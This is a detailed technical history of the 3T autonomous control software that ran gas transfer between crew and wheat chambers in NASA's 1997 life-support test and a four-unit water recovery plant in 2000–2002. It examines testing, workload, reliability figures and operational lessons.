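The handover and the backup injection were both reasonable responses to a low reading, and each could have passed a separate test. The problem appeared only when the tank pressure and the chamber concentration were in particular ranges at the same time. Malin thinks conventional testing was unlikely to find the problem, because a tester would have had to think of this combination of devices and controllers beforehand.

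Malin, Flores and colleagues describe a simpler, hypothetical example of the same problem. A designer checks that the software opens a valve to fill a tank, but forgets a second valve on the same pipe. That valve is normally open, but an earlier command may have closed it. The designer may not notice the mistake until the tank is nearly empty and equipment that depends on it has failed.

Malin's group developed CONFIG, so it is not a neutral judge of what other methods would have missed. A systematic check of every combination of thresholds might also have found the carbon dioxide fault. But the simulation found the fault after the developers had already tested the software themselves, which is good evidence that their tests were not enough.

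It is less clear how much harm the fault could have done. Malin says the switch failed only between the alert and alarm levels, which implies that it would have worked once the concentration fell further. In that case, the wheat might have been short of carbon dioxide for a while and produced less oxygen. Malin gives no date for the test and does not mention a correction, so it is unclear whether the fault was present when 3T began controlling the gases in October 1997.

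### Simulating the water processor

Malin's group later built a CONFIG model of the biological water processor. The 3T code needed almost no changes to control it. The group removed some display code that worked only on one type of computer and connected the rest of the code to the simulation over a local network, much as it would connect to the hardware. In the simulation, 3T kept the water in the unit's gas-liquid separator at the right level and shut the unit down when the level went too high or too low.

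By the time of the 2002 paper, 3T was already running the real plant, so these results came too late to serve as a test before startup. The model also simplified the microbes, using linear equations for their consumption of organic carbon and ammonia and leaving out the initial growth of the colonies. Malin, Flores and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the water laboratory were related to the microbes' sensitivity to their environment, which CONFIG could not yet simulate. The model was therefore better suited to checking valves, pumps and water levels than to predicting trouble with the microbes.

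### Memory leaks

A program has a *memory leak* when it repeatedly takes up memory without releasing it. The loss may be too small to notice at first, but eventually the program can slow down or crash. Bonasso and colleagues found leaks in all the software they had developed and installed in the water laboratory, including the skill managers, the sequencer and the programs that exchanged data with them.

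Normal debugging had not revealed the leaks because their effects took weeks to appear. The leaks might never have mattered on a robot that ran for a few hours. Long deployments let engineers study failures like these, which is partly why Freed, Bonasso and colleagues value them in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*.

Bonasso and colleagues recommend measuring memory use for several days before delivering the software. This can reveal a leak long before it causes a failure. For example, a program with 60 megabytes to spare that loses one megabyte a day will run for two months, but the steady loss should be visible within the first week.

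Several days may still be too short to catch a leak in a procedure that seldom runs. The wick in the evaporation unit lasted about 45 days, and the engineers started a special drying procedure before replacing it. A simulation running at 20 times real time, as CONFIG did, would reach that procedure in a little over two days. But in the setup Malin's group used for the gas transfer tests, the real skill managers were not running, so the simulation could have exposed a leak in the sequencer but not in the skill managers.

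## Moving oxygen and carbon dioxide between crew and wheat in 1997

3T began controlling the gases on 6 October 1997, 17 days after two men and two women entered the crew chamber for the 91-day test. The wheat grew in a separate chamber, so the engineers removed oxygen from the wheat chamber and carbon dioxide from the crew chamber, stored both gases and moved them as needed. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, say the product gas transfer system was built because the chambers were separate. Edeen and Pickering describe the test as the first in the US space programme to combine biological systems and machines for recovering air, water and solid waste.

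### Chambers, machines and tanks

Brasseaux, Graf and colleagues (1998) report in *Performance of the Physicochemical Air Revitalization System* that the machines did about 75 per cent of the air recycling. One machine trapped carbon dioxide from the cabin air in a porous material called a molecular sieve. Another combined carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make water and methane, and an oxygen generator split water into oxygen and hydrogen. A separate unit removed trace contaminants.

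The wheat took up the rest of the carbon dioxide. On average it absorbed as much as 1.1 people produce, or 27.5 per cent of the output of four people, which agrees well with the machines' share.

According to Kortenkamp and colleagues, the incinerator drew its air from the wheat chamber's airlock and vented its exhaust there. After treatment to remove trace contaminants, the carbon dioxide from the exhaust went to the wheat. The engineers also used the airlock for germinating seeds, planting and harvesting. Dorais and colleagues show a layout with an oxygen tank, a tank and an accumulator for carbon dioxide, and a bottle of carbon dioxide as an outside supply.

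### Competing uses for the wheat's oxygen

The crop produced barely enough oxygen for one person. According to figures from the 1996 test, a person breathes out 0.93 kg of carbon dioxide and uses 0.72 kg of oxygen a day. A crop that removes 1.1 times that much carbon dioxide takes up about 1.02 kg a day. If it releases one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide, it produces about 0.74 kg of oxygen a day. The surplus over the four days between waste burns is roughly 0.1 kg.

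The incinerator also used the wheat's oxygen. Kortenkamp and colleagues point out that, while running, it used oxygen much faster than the crew or any other part of a life-support system. The crop released only about 31 grams an hour, so the oxygen for a burn had to be stored beforehand. Each kilogram stored for the incinerator was one that the crew chamber did not receive from the wheat, and the oxygen generator or a bottle would have had to replace most of it.

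Kortenkamp and colleagues note that oxygen can also be dissolved in water for plants and for the microbes that clean waste water. They add that the chambers themselves can store oxygen. Too much oxygen in a room is a fire hazard and too little harms people, but between those limits, lowering the setpoint slightly frees oxygen for other uses.

If each of the crew chamber's three storeys was 2.5 metres high, the chamber held about 220 cubic metres of air. Lowering the oxygen concentration by half a percentage point would free about 1.5 kg of oxygen, enough for one person to breathe for two days. Kortenkamp and colleagues list this as an option but do not report that anyone used it in 1997.

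### The software's five tasks

Schreckenghost and colleagues list five tasks that 3T performed during the test:

1. Remove oxygen from the wheat chamber and inject carbon dioxide, to hold both at the setpoints the wheat needed.
2. Store oxygen from the wheat and move it to the crew chamber.
3. Store oxygen from the wheat and supply it for burning waste.
4. Choose the best available source of carbon dioxide for the wheat and configure the equipment to use it.
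5. Reconfigure the system for waste burns every four days, and for harvesting and replanting every 16 to 24 days.

Carbon dioxide in the wheat chamber needed a controller that ran all the time, whereas an engineer could have managed the oxygen with a few checks a day. If the chamber held 27 cubic metres of air, as it did in 1995, it would have contained about 49 grams of carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million, the alert level in the simulation tests. An average crop took up about 43 grams an hour, so it could use most of this gas in little more than an hour if the supply stopped, although its uptake would slow as the gas ran out. The same crop would raise the oxygen concentration by only about two percentage points a day.

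The wheat could get its carbon dioxide from the crew's air, the incinerator's exhaust or a pressurised bottle. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not define the "best" source, but the aim of recycling favours the first two, since a crew on a real mission would have to carry any bottled gas. Light and the age of the crop limited how much carbon dioxide the wheat could take up, so when it used gas from the incinerator, it took less from the crew, and the machines had to process the difference. The fault exposed by the simulation tests was in this fourth task, where the software failed to switch away from a depleted accumulator.

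Dorais and colleagues describe what each of the three tiers did. The planner managed the stored oxygen and the airlock, which several activities needed. The sequencer maintained the gas concentrations in the wheat chamber and, during a burn, the oxygen concentration in the airlock. It also detected conditions that required a warning and ran the recovery procedures. The skill manager operated the hardware and stored the data.

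### Preparing for a waste burn

Malin and Schreckenghost (2001), in *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, follow one task through all three tiers. The planner starts with the task of accumulating oxygen for incineration. When the time comes, it passes a task called "prepare for incineration" to the sequencer. The RAP for this task has three methods:

| Stage | Context | Steps in the sequencer | Work for the skill manager |
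|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Preparation has not begun | Empty the oxygen buffer tank, stop the oxygen transfer, issue a message | Turn the pump on; later close the oxygen isolation valve and turn the pump off |
| Monitor | Preparation has begun and the oxygen reservoir is not full | Measure the pressure in the reservoir | Read the oxygen pressure |
| Finish | Preparation has begun and the reservoir is full | Mark the reservoir as full, issue a message | None |

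At first, only the start method applies. The sequencer enables the skills that run the pump and close the valve. This stops a transfer, presumably the flow of oxygen to the crew chamber, so that the wheat's oxygen collects in storage instead.

Once preparation has begun, the context of the start method no longer holds, and the monitoring method applies while the pressure is below the full mark. When the pressure reaches that mark, the finish method applies, and the sequencer records in its memory that the reservoir is full. The planner reads this record, treats the accumulation as complete and can go on to the burn. The planner then changes the gas setpoints in the airlock, and the sequencer holds the new oxygen concentration while the incinerator draws air from the airlock.

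This task begins in the planner because oxygen accumulates slowly. At the crop's average output, storing one kilogram takes about 32 hours. If a burn needed that much, preparation had to start more than a day ahead, which is beyond the sequencer's time horizon.

The example has no method for a reservoir that never fills. If a tank leaked, the pressure would stay low and the monitoring method would keep applying. A timeout could turn this into a failure, and the planner could then postpone the burn. Malin and Schreckenghost present the example on a single slide, so the RAP that ran in 1997 may well have had more methods and a time limit.

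The example also depends on the sequencer's memory more than the valve RAP in the water plant did. The valve RAP could check a valve's position with a sensor, but the sequencer has to store the fact that preparation has begun. If it restarted and lost this fact, the start method would fit again and the sequencer would empty the buffer tank a second time. This would do little harm if the buffer tank and the reservoir were separate. But the layout from Dorais and colleagues has only one oxygen tank. If "buffer tank" and "reservoir" both refer to that tank, the sequencer would discard the oxygen it had just saved.

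### Fitting burns and harvests around the daily transfer

According to Barta, the engineers sowed all four quarters of the wheat chamber on 23 July 1997, 58 days before the crew's test began. To stagger the harvests, they planned to cut these first crops at 18, 38, 58 and 82 days and grow every later crop for 83 days. One quarter would then be ready about every 21 days.

The real schedule was less regular. Barta lists later sowings on 7 August, 27 August and 16 September, 20 days apart, and then on 2, 7 and 21 October. The engineers lost some wheat and planted extra, which may explain the short gap in early October. They also left the last quarter unplanted to save money. Schreckenghost and colleagues give the interval between harvests as 16 to 24 days, while Dorais and colleagues give 16 to 20.

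Burns and harvests both needed the airlock, and people could hardly work in it while the incinerator was using it for air and exhaust. Suppose burns take place every four days and harvests every 20. If one harvest falls on a burn day, every later harvest will too. Moving the first harvest by two days removes all the clashes, but only while both intervals stay fixed. A harvest that came 18 or 22 days after the last one would fall on a burn day again. Germinating seeds also needed time in the airlock, with only three clear days between burns.

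The planner had to schedule these events around a gas transfer that continued every day. Each harvest removed the most mature quarter of the crop, which was replaced with seedlings that produced little oxygen. Each burn used stored oxygen and produced carbon dioxide. The software had to reconfigure the system before each event and restore normal operation afterwards. It also had to stop injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the wheat chamber for planting and harvest.

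Kortenkamp and colleagues call the planner essential for managing these changes. An engineer with a calendar could probably have chosen the dates, since there were only a few recurring events and one airlock. The planner was more useful for linking each date to the work that had to come before it, such as saving oxygen, and for passing each task to the sequencer on time. Kortenkamp and colleagues concluded that even this small application needed more detailed schedules, with more exact start and stop times for activities.

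The planner had few harvests to handle during the test. At intervals of 16 to 24 days, only three to five fit into the period when 3T was in control, and only two of the sowings on Barta's list fall within it. Burns were more frequent. One every four days would make about 18, but Schreckenghost and colleagues report that burning took place only during portions of the test, so there were probably fewer. Barta gives the total faeces burned as 8.2 kg.

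### Seventy-three days or seventy-four

Schreckenghost and colleagues state that the software operated continuously from 6 October to 19 December 1997. That is 74 days if the first day is excluded, as it is when 19 September to 19 December is counted as 91 days. Dorais and colleagues report 73 days of round-the-clock operation, and Kortenkamp and colleagues in 2001 gave "73 straight days". Starting late on the first day or stopping early on the last could account for the difference.

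The software was therefore in control for about four-fifths of the crewed test. The late start may be related to how the team installed it. Dorais and colleagues explain that the engineers could start the tiers one at a time, from the skill manager upwards, because a person could do the work of any tier not yet running.

It is harder to confirm that the run was unbroken. Packham recalls a power cut across Johnson Space Center during the test, but does not give its date. The backup generators failed to start, and all the life-support systems briefly lost power. If this happened after 6 October, the gas transfer must have stopped briefly too, even if the control computers had their own emergency power.

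### Console hours

Test engineers supervised the software from the control room. The test rules did not allow them to monitor or control the gas transfer from their offices, so 3T sounded an alarm in the control room when it detected a condition that needed human attention.

Schreckenghost and colleagues compare the engineers' workload with the two daily shifts of earlier tests, or 112 hours a week. In 1997 the gas transfer typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each burn and three hours for each planting and harvest. These figures give the following weekly averages:

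| Work | Hours each time | Interval | Average hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | – | – | 6–8 |
| Planting and harvest | 3 | 20 days | 1 |
| Waste burn | 6 | 4 days | 10.5 |
| **Total without burns** | | | **7–9** |
| **Total with burns** | | | **17.5–19.5** |

The totals assume that the extra hours were in addition to the routine ones, and that a harvest and the next planting together took three hours. Using an interval of 16 or 24 days would change the totals by at most about 15 minutes. Individual weeks varied more, and one with two burns and a harvest would have taken 21 to 23 hours.

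Average weekly console time was 92 to 94 per cent below 112 hours in weeks without burns and about 83 per cent below it in weeks with them. In regular use, the incinerator took more of the engineers' time than everything else combined, probably in part because someone had to start its control software and reconnect the data links for every burn. Malin and Schreckenghost list burns, planting and harvest, and sensor calibration as the tasks that still involved a person.

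These percentages only loosely measure what 3T saved, because the first of the earlier tests had only one person inside and the next two had no wheat to exchange gases with. The team did not run the 1997 gas transfer by hand for comparison, which would have been the most direct way to measure the saving.

The two sets of hours may also cover different work. Dorais and colleagues describe the earlier figure as at least 16 hours a day at the workstation for controlling the life-support systems. The 1997 figure covers the gas transfer, which was only one part of the life support in that test. Other engineers staffed the control room around the clock for all 91 days, so someone was always there to hear 3T's alarms. The published console hours do not include those engineers' time.

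3T probably still saved labor. Most of the extra work for burns and harvests would also have been necessary under manual control, so the fairest comparison is between the routine hours. Routine work with 3T took six to eight hours a week, or about an hour a day. To match that by hand, an engineer would have had to manage the wheat chamber's carbon dioxide and oxygen, the storage tanks and the choice of gas source in the same time. This seems unlikely without some other automatic controller, because the crop could use up most of its carbon dioxide in little more than an hour. A simpler program that held the setpoints might have saved many of the same hours, so the comparison does not show how much of the saving came from the planner and sequencer.

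The figures also exclude the time the team spent writing and revising the software, and they do not separate routine checks from times when engineers took manual control. Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, mentions safety and unavailable instruments among the reasons for taking manual control.

### The crew's maintenance work

The console hours saved were those of engineers outside the chamber. In their 1998 conference paper on the test, Schreckenghost and colleagues write that the software was meant to reduce the crew's involvement in routine control, since people on a distant base could not watch the equipment continuously. In Houston, engineers in the control room did that work, so the test did not measure how much crew time 3T would save on a base.

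Dorais and colleagues report that the four crew members spent roughly 1.5 hours each day on maintenance and repair. Their source is *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III 90-day Test* (Lewis, Packham and colleagues, 1998), an account of the test from inside the chamber. The wording could mean 1.5 hours for the whole crew, but Dorais and colleagues use the figure in a discussion of hours per person, so it probably means 1.5 hours each. In that case, the crew spent about 42 hours a week on this work, more than twice the console time for the gas transfer in an average week with burns.

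The four crew members shared the work unevenly. Packham explains that two were life-support specialists, who maintained and repaired the equipment with the control room. Another coordinated the scientific experiments, and Packham, as commander, represented the crew to people outside. Equipment failed at all hours, so the specialists and sometimes the others had to get up at night to deal with it. They spoke directly to the engineers outside who knew each system, rather than through a single contact as space shuttle astronauts did.

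Packham found that nobody could schedule this work in detail. A planner cannot predict, for example, when a pump will fail. The crew worked from a list of jobs instead and chose when to do each one, unless it had to happen at a particular time. For the gas transfer, by contrast, Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted more exact start and stop times, which was feasible because a planner can schedule a burn well in advance.

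Dorais and colleagues compare the crew's workload with a proposed timetable for a 600-day stay on Mars. The timetable allows each person one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair all the equipment. The Houston crew spent 50% more time than that on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers were available to help at any hour and the crew had only a small part of the equipment that a Mars base would need.

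## Running the four-unit water recovery plant

The next plant that 3T ran was the integrated water recovery system of 2000–2002, which supplied nobody with drinking water. If it failed, the engineers could lose weeks of work, but no crew would go short of water. The 1997 crew had drunk recycled water for all 91 days, as Pickering and Edeen (1998) report in *Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III Water Recovery System Operation*, but that water came from an earlier system, and 3T handled only the gases.

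The volunteers who supplied urine and wash water used a liquid soap with the formula planned for the space station. At each donation site they pressed a button, and a computer weighed and recorded the donation before sending it to the feed tank. *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003) lists another ingredient of the feed, a simulated humidity condensate that the team mixed from prepared solutions to stand in for the moisture a crew breathes out.

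The water team aimed to make water of drinkable quality for at least six months, using hardware designed to work in microgravity, according to Pickering, Wines and colleagues (2001), in *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test*. Bonasso and colleagues give a target for the water at each stage:

| | Feed | After the biological processor | After reverse osmosis and evaporation | After post-processing | Typical tap water |
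|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium (mg/L) | 800 | 300 | 75 | Under 0.5 | – |
| Organic carbon (mg/L) | 600 | 20 | 3 | Under 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conductivity (mS), a sign of dissolved salts | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | Under 0.01 | 0.15 |

Under these targets, the biological water processor removes 97 per cent of the organic carbon and none of the salts. Reverse osmosis and evaporation then remove 97 per cent of the salts. The last unit has the least carbon and salt to remove, but the water it produces must contain less of both than tap water.

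### What each unit measured and adjusted

| Unit | Measured | Adjusted | Reasons for automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological water processor | Water level in the gas-liquid separator; pressures in the recycling loop and nitrifier tubes | Speed of the feed pump | Water level too high or too low; abnormal pressure in the loop or a tube |
| Reverse osmosis | Level in the separator upstream; pressures; conductivity of the clean water | Pumps, valves and phase of the cycle | Back-pressure on the membranes; conductivity of the clean water; loss of pressure in the recirculation loops |
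| Air evaporation | Levels of brine and condensate; conductivity of the condensate | Heaters, blower and condensate pump | Overheating; loss of coolant from the heat exchanger |
| Post-processing | Inlet pressure; organic carbon; conductivity of the output; weight of the product tank | Oxygen supply, number of lamps and destination of the water | Overheated lamps; high conductivity of the output |

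Waste water first enters a tank packed with ceramic saddles. Microbes on the saddles break down organic carbon using nitrates and nitrites instead of oxygen gas. These come from the nitrifier, the next stage in the loop, where other microbes line eight coiled tubes, each 300 feet (91 metres) long. Pumps force air through the tubes, and the microbes use its oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrates and nitrites. Each group of microbes depends on the other. According to Malin and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the liquid returns to the packed tank and the other 5 per cent goes on to reverse osmosis. At that ratio, water passes around the loop about 20 times on average before it leaves.

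The gas-liquid separator sat between the nitrifier and the exit, and vented the gases the microbes produced. The main control task in this unit was to keep the separator about half full. The reverse osmosis pump drew water from it at a constant rate, so 3T held the level by speeding up or slowing down the feed pump.

Each reverse osmosis cycle began with the *primary* phase. The unit drew water into a coiled pipe that served as a reservoir, and circulated it at high pressure through a large outer loop while clean water passed through the membranes. As the remaining water grew saltier, less of it got through. The unit switched to its *secondary* phase when the concentration passed a preset level (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005, *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*). A second pump then drove the brine faster around a smaller inner loop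 to keep up the output of clean water. When the output still fell too far, 3T purged the brine to the evaporation unit and started again. Every few cycles, it also ran the water backwards through the inner loop to clear particles off the membranes, an operation the engineers called a *slough*.

About 85 per cent of the clean water came through the membranes, and the evaporation unit recovered the other 15 per cent from the brine in batches. When the brine in the unit's reservoir reached the second level switch, 3T turned on the unit, and hot air blew across a wick soaked with brine. The water evaporated, leaving the salts on the wick, and a heat exchanger cooled the air so that the water condensed into a tank. When the lowest level switch read dry, the unit went into standby until the next purge. The engineers knew to replace the wick when the conductivity of the condensate rose.

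The post-processing unit removed the last inorganic material with three beds of ion exchange resin, and the last organic carbon with ultraviolet lamps and oxygen. When a rise in inlet pressure showed that water was arriving, 3T started an oxygen concentrator and turned on as many lamps as the measured organic carbon required. It switched them off when the pressure fell. It also calculated the average organic carbon in the product water and sent the output back to the feed tank if the average was too high.

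### How the units reached standby without a plan

If high pressure triggered an automatic shutdown of the reverse osmosis unit, units both upstream and downstream were affected. The evaporation unit began pumping its condensate to post-processing, as it normally did whenever reverse osmosis was not sending any water. With no new brine, its reservoir ran dry and its condensate tank emptied. It then went into standby, and so did the post-processing unit, which had no water coming in.

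Upstream, nothing was drawing water from the separator any more, so its level rose. 3T slowed the feed pump, as it did for any rise. The level kept rising, and 3T kept slowing the pump until it stopped. At that point the biological processor was in standby too.

The team wrote rules for running each unit, and the same rules stopped the units in a sensible order when the water stopped moving, so no separate procedure was needed to put the whole plant into standby. This worked because each unit could detect a change in its supply or demand from a level or a pressure. Where a shortage shows up less directly, as when two units share a power supply, local rules might leave both units running badly.

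The safety of the arrangement depended on how long each unit could stay in standby. An empty tank did no harm to the evaporation and post-processing units, but the microbes in the biological processor could go only five or six hours without feed water. The recycling pump could presumably keep the water already in the loop moving, but Bonasso and colleagues do not say how long the microbes would last on it. For a long stoppage, the engineers could use the biological processor's extra pipework and separate outflow pump to keep treating waste water without the reverse osmosis unit.

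The units exchanged some information. The reverse osmosis procedures checked the separator's level before drawing on it. When all the resin in the post-processing unit was used up, the two units upstream detected the high conductivity of its output and sent their water back to the feed tank. For planned work, the staff used the display screens to mark a unit as unavailable, and 3T rerouted the water around it. For example, when the evaporation unit was off for a wick change, brine went to an overflow tank, and 3T later pumped it back to the reservoir. When the post-processing unit was off, the clean water went to the feed tank or down the drain, depending on the needs of the test.

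Malin and colleagues state that 3T's top tier, the planner, played no part in controlling the water plant, which ran on the skills and the sequencer alone. The test engineers instead chose the flow rates and the configuration, decided when to change configurations, and scheduled maintenance. However, about halfway through the test, the team added a small scheduler for clearing the nitrifier tubes, and Bonasso and colleagues count this as a use of the top tier.

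The water test therefore provides good evidence about the lower two tiers and very little about the planner. In *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems*, Muscettola, Kortenkamp (who had helped to build the control system) and colleagues (2005) write that neither the 1997 software nor the water software could deal convincingly with several interacting subsystems, coordinate long-term resource use with mission planning, or demonstrate recovery from serious faults. The last criticism seems harsh, because the water plant's shutdowns and reroutings were forms of recovery. The criticism about joint planning is fair, because the engineers had arranged the plant so that it needed hardly any.

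### Test points and smaller resin beds

The water team divided the test into five *test points*, each with its own configuration:

1. Waste from two people, with the plant running 24 hours a day.
2. The same, with condensate from the evaporation unit returned to the feed tank.
3. Waste from four people, 24 hours a day, with the condensate returned.
4. Waste from two people, 18 hours a day.
5. The same, with the condensate returned.

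The returned condensate went through the whole plant again, which reduced the load on the resin. The 18-hour points left six hours a day for maintenance. To treat a full day's waste in 18 hours, the plant had to run a third faster, and for four people it had to run twice as fast. At these higher rates, the reverse osmosis unit sent some of its water back to the feed tank during the saltiest part of each cycle.

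Each test point was to last until the plant could no longer make drinkable water, as shown by organic carbon rising above a set level in the water leaving the third and last resin bed. The engineers expected this to take 30 to 40 days. Soon after starting the first test point in January 2001, they found the beds were performing so well that each point might take three months. Five points of that length would have kept the plant running until the spring of 2002.

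To shorten the test, the team cut the beds to a third of their original size and restarted from the first test point in March 2001. The last bed of the last test point gave out on 25 December. The five points took a little over nine months, averaging about 56 days each. If bed life had shrunk in proportion to bed size, a three-month point would have taken one month. The returned condensate probably made some of the beds last longer, but it is hard to tell how much because Bonasso and colleagues do not give the length of each point.

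Smaller beds made the schedule manageable but left less evidence about how long a full-size bed lasts. The three-month figure was a projection from the first weeks, and the team apparently never ran a full-size bed until it was spent. However, the control software had to handle more bed changes and more configurations than it would have in the same time with the large beds.

The plant appears to have met its six-month aim. Each test point ended only when the water failed the standard, so nine months of test points should include well over six months of drinkable water, even after subtracting stoppages and periods when the plant rejected its output. However, the team presumably fitted fresh resin for each point, so no single set of beds lasted that long.

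The team kept running the plant after Christmas, using the configuration of the first test point from January to mid-April 2002 to support a Texas Tech University study of antibiotics.

### How often to clean the membranes

At the start of the test, 3T cleaned the reverse osmosis membranes after every eight 4.5-hour cycles, or every 36 hours. The engineers later noticed that the quality of the clean water tended to drop towards the end of the last two cycles before a cleaning. They tried shorter intervals and settled on four cycles, or 18 hours, which kept the quality consistently high.

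The engineers took more than a week and a half to choose the number of cycles between cleanings, or sloughs, though changing it in the software was trivial. The unit completes about 56 cycles in that time, enough for seven intervals of eight cycles or fourteen of four. They could not have decided much faster, because they had so few repetitions and the water quality also varied for other reasons. Cleaning more often took very little running time, since each slough lasted at most four minutes.

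The engineer responsible for the unit had to compare the water quality with the number of sloughs, but the data logs could miss some of them. The skills broadcast their readings every 15 seconds, while the logs kept only one reading every five minutes to limit the amount of data. A four-minute slough would fall between two log entries at least one time in five, and a shorter one more often. The software team therefore added a detector to the unit's display program. It checked the 15-second data for the recirculation pump running in reverse at a third of its normal speed, which was the sign of a slough, and recorded a yes or no in the five-minute log.

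The detector remained useful because the four-cycle cleaning interval could need changing, sometimes as often as once a month, after a new membrane was installed or when a test point recycled a different amount of water. The engineers optimised the interval themselves, although 3T automated the cleaning.

### Counting the water that never reached the tank

The second change concerned the calculation that decided whether the product water was good enough to keep. The post-processing unit's skills kept a running average of organic carbon, weighted by volume:

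average = (*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + …) ÷ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)

Here each *v* is a small volume of water added to the product tank and each *c* is the concentration of organic carbon in that water when it arrived. An analyser measured the concentrations and a scale under the tank measured the volumes. The skills compared the average with an allowed value. Averaging allows for brief lapses in water quality. If 90 litres at 0.3 mg/L are followed by 10 litres at 2 mg/L, the average is 0.47 mg/L, still below the target of 0.5 mg/L.

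When a reading was too high, 3T sent the water back to the feed tank. No water reached the product tank, so the scale showed no change and the calculation did not advance. This hardly mattered early in the test, when high readings were few and short. As the wicks and membranes aged, high readings became more frequent and lasted longer, and the calculated values became less accurate.

To continue the calculation, the software needed the volume of water that would otherwise have reached the tank. This could be worked out from the flow rates in the reverse osmosis and evaporation units, but the post-processing skills could not read those rates because the reverse osmosis skills ran on a separate rack of computers. The sequencer received data from all the units, so the team wrote a new RAP that took over the calculation whenever the plant was rejecting its output. Once the average fell below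 the allowed value, the RAP directed the water back to the product tank and gave the skills its latest figures as a new starting point.

After such an episode, the average included water that had never entered the tank, so it reflected the plant's output and no longer exactly matched the tank's contents. Because that water was of the worst quality, the calculated average was probably higher than the true one, which is an error on the safe side.

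Bonasso and colleagues present this as a need that nobody foresaw, but it also shows a drawback of dividing the plant into units. Separate skill managers prevented a fault in one unit from stopping the others, but also left each unit unable to use its neighbours' measurements. The sequencer could make up for this because the calculation was slow enough for it to handle.

### Who approved the changes

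During the first month of the full test, the software team could change the control code without a formal procedure. After that, it placed the code under configuration control and discussed every code change with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing it in the plant. Bonasso and colleagues report that the water team appreciated how quickly approved changes then took effect.

A programmer could replace a RAP while the plant was running, so changes could appear quickly. The condensate pump's procedure grew this way. At first it ran the pump only when reverse osmosis was not supplying the post-processing unit. Later versions also ran the pump when the condensate tank was full, kept it off when the conductivity of the final output was too high, and allowed for test points that returned the condensate to the feed tank. The team could add items to the main display in the same way,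 such as the time elapsed in the current reverse osmosis phase.

Skills were less convenient to change because the team had to compile them. This mattered most for calibration. When a sensor drifted, someone had to work out new constants for its conversion equation, recompile the skill and restart it. Kortenkamp and colleagues described this as a limitation in 2001. They wrote that routine recalibration meant stopping the autonomy software, changing values by hand and restarting it, and that even small changes to the plant or its goals required significant and expensive recoding. Bonasso and colleagues emphasised after the test that only the affected unit had to stop, and only for the few seconds its skills needed to reconnect.

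The two accounts describe the same procedure and share two authors. The 2001 paper argued for software that could learn and adapt by itself, so it emphasized the programmer's labour. The later article was about keeping the plant running, and a few seconds of lost time hardly matters for that. The plant lost very little time to changes, but they took a good deal of skilled work, and nobody published a figure for the hours.

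### Checking the 98.75 per cent

Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours, or about 98.8 per cent. The software team's goal was 95 per cent.

The monthly downtime figure fits less well. The two totals differ by 84 hours, and 6,768 hours is 282 days, or just over nine months. That makes about nine hours of downtime a month, but Bonasso and colleagues put it "on the order of only 6 hours". Spreading the 84 hours over the 14.5 months from February 2001 to mid-April 2002 gives 5.8 hours a month, so they may have taken the hours from one period and the months from another. If the 84 hours did cover all 14.5 months, the software would have run for 99.2 per cent of the time, and the published percentage would be too low.

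The published lengths of the test differ as well:

| Length | Given by | Dates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 months (6,768 hours) | Bonasso and colleagues | 18 March to 25 December 2001, from the restart to the end of the last test point |
| 12 months | Schreckenghost and colleagues | Spring 2001 to spring 2002 |
| 14.5 months | Bonasso and colleagues, by their dates | February 2001 to 15 April 2002, when nobody had to stay overnight |
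| 16 months | Bonasso and colleagues | December 2000 to April 2002, with all four units running |
| Over 18 months | Muscettola and colleagues | None exactly, though the plant ran for two years if the first two units are included |

Most of these lengths are reasonable descriptions of different periods, but Schreckenghost and colleagues give the same 98.75 per cent for the 12-month test. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that would mean about 110 hours of downtime instead of 84. The total of 6,768 hours closely fits the five test points, so the percentage probably covers only those and excludes the operation from January to April 2002.

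It is harder to tell what counted as downtime, because neither group defines it. Bonasso and colleagues write that the software "ran unattended", while Schreckenghost and colleagues write that it "operated continuously". These claims differ, since software can run continuously with an engineer present all day, and it can run unattended while half the plant is in standby.

The count cannot have included the planned daily breaks. The two 18-hour test points set aside six hours a day for maintenance. Two weeks of that schedule would use up all 84 hours, and the two points together almost certainly lasted longer. The figure therefore cannot be the share of time the plant spent treating water.

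The downtime figure may also leave out some breakdowns. Hardware failures halted the plant about 25 times during the test, and the building lost power five or six times. If these events made up all the downtime, each lasted less than three hours on average. That is plausible for a restart but short for replacing a failed main pump, which happened at least once. The team may have counted only the hours when the control software was down, not those when it was running normally but the plant needed a repair.

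Schreckenghost and colleagues mention that engineers occasionally suspended automatic control to test revised control actions by hand. The rest of the software kept running, so these periods probably did not count as downtime, although a person was controlling part of the plant. The 98.75 per cent figure is best read as the availability of the control software, not the proportion of time in which the plant made drinkable water or needed no human help. That availability is a strong result for experimental equipment, and correcting the downtime from six hours a month to nine barely weakens it.

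Someone else could have worked out what proportion of the time each unit was running, in standby or shut down. Bonasso and colleagues offered the control code and the data logs for the entire test to anyone who asked, and readings at five-minute intervals would be enough for the calculation.

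## Leaving the controller unattended

The water team agreed to leave the plant unattended in February 2001, about ten months after the first two units started. The team had left the equipment alone overnight in the spring of 2000 and lost its microbes.

### The failing power supply

At that time 3T was running the biological water processor and the reverse osmosis unit. Someone made a last check at about 11 pm, and then the laboratory was empty until morning. The power supply in the rack that controlled the biological processor began to fail, but at first this only made the rack's computers reset occasionally. Each reset set the pump speeds to zero and cut off the feed water. The microbes could survive five or six hours in that state, so a reset soon after the last check killed them before anyone came in.

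After the first such night, the team needed two weeks to establish new colonies. Bonasso and colleagues recall that the cause of the reset was unclear because the system ran normally for days after a restart. The water team had nothing obvious to repair, so it put people on watch around the clock.

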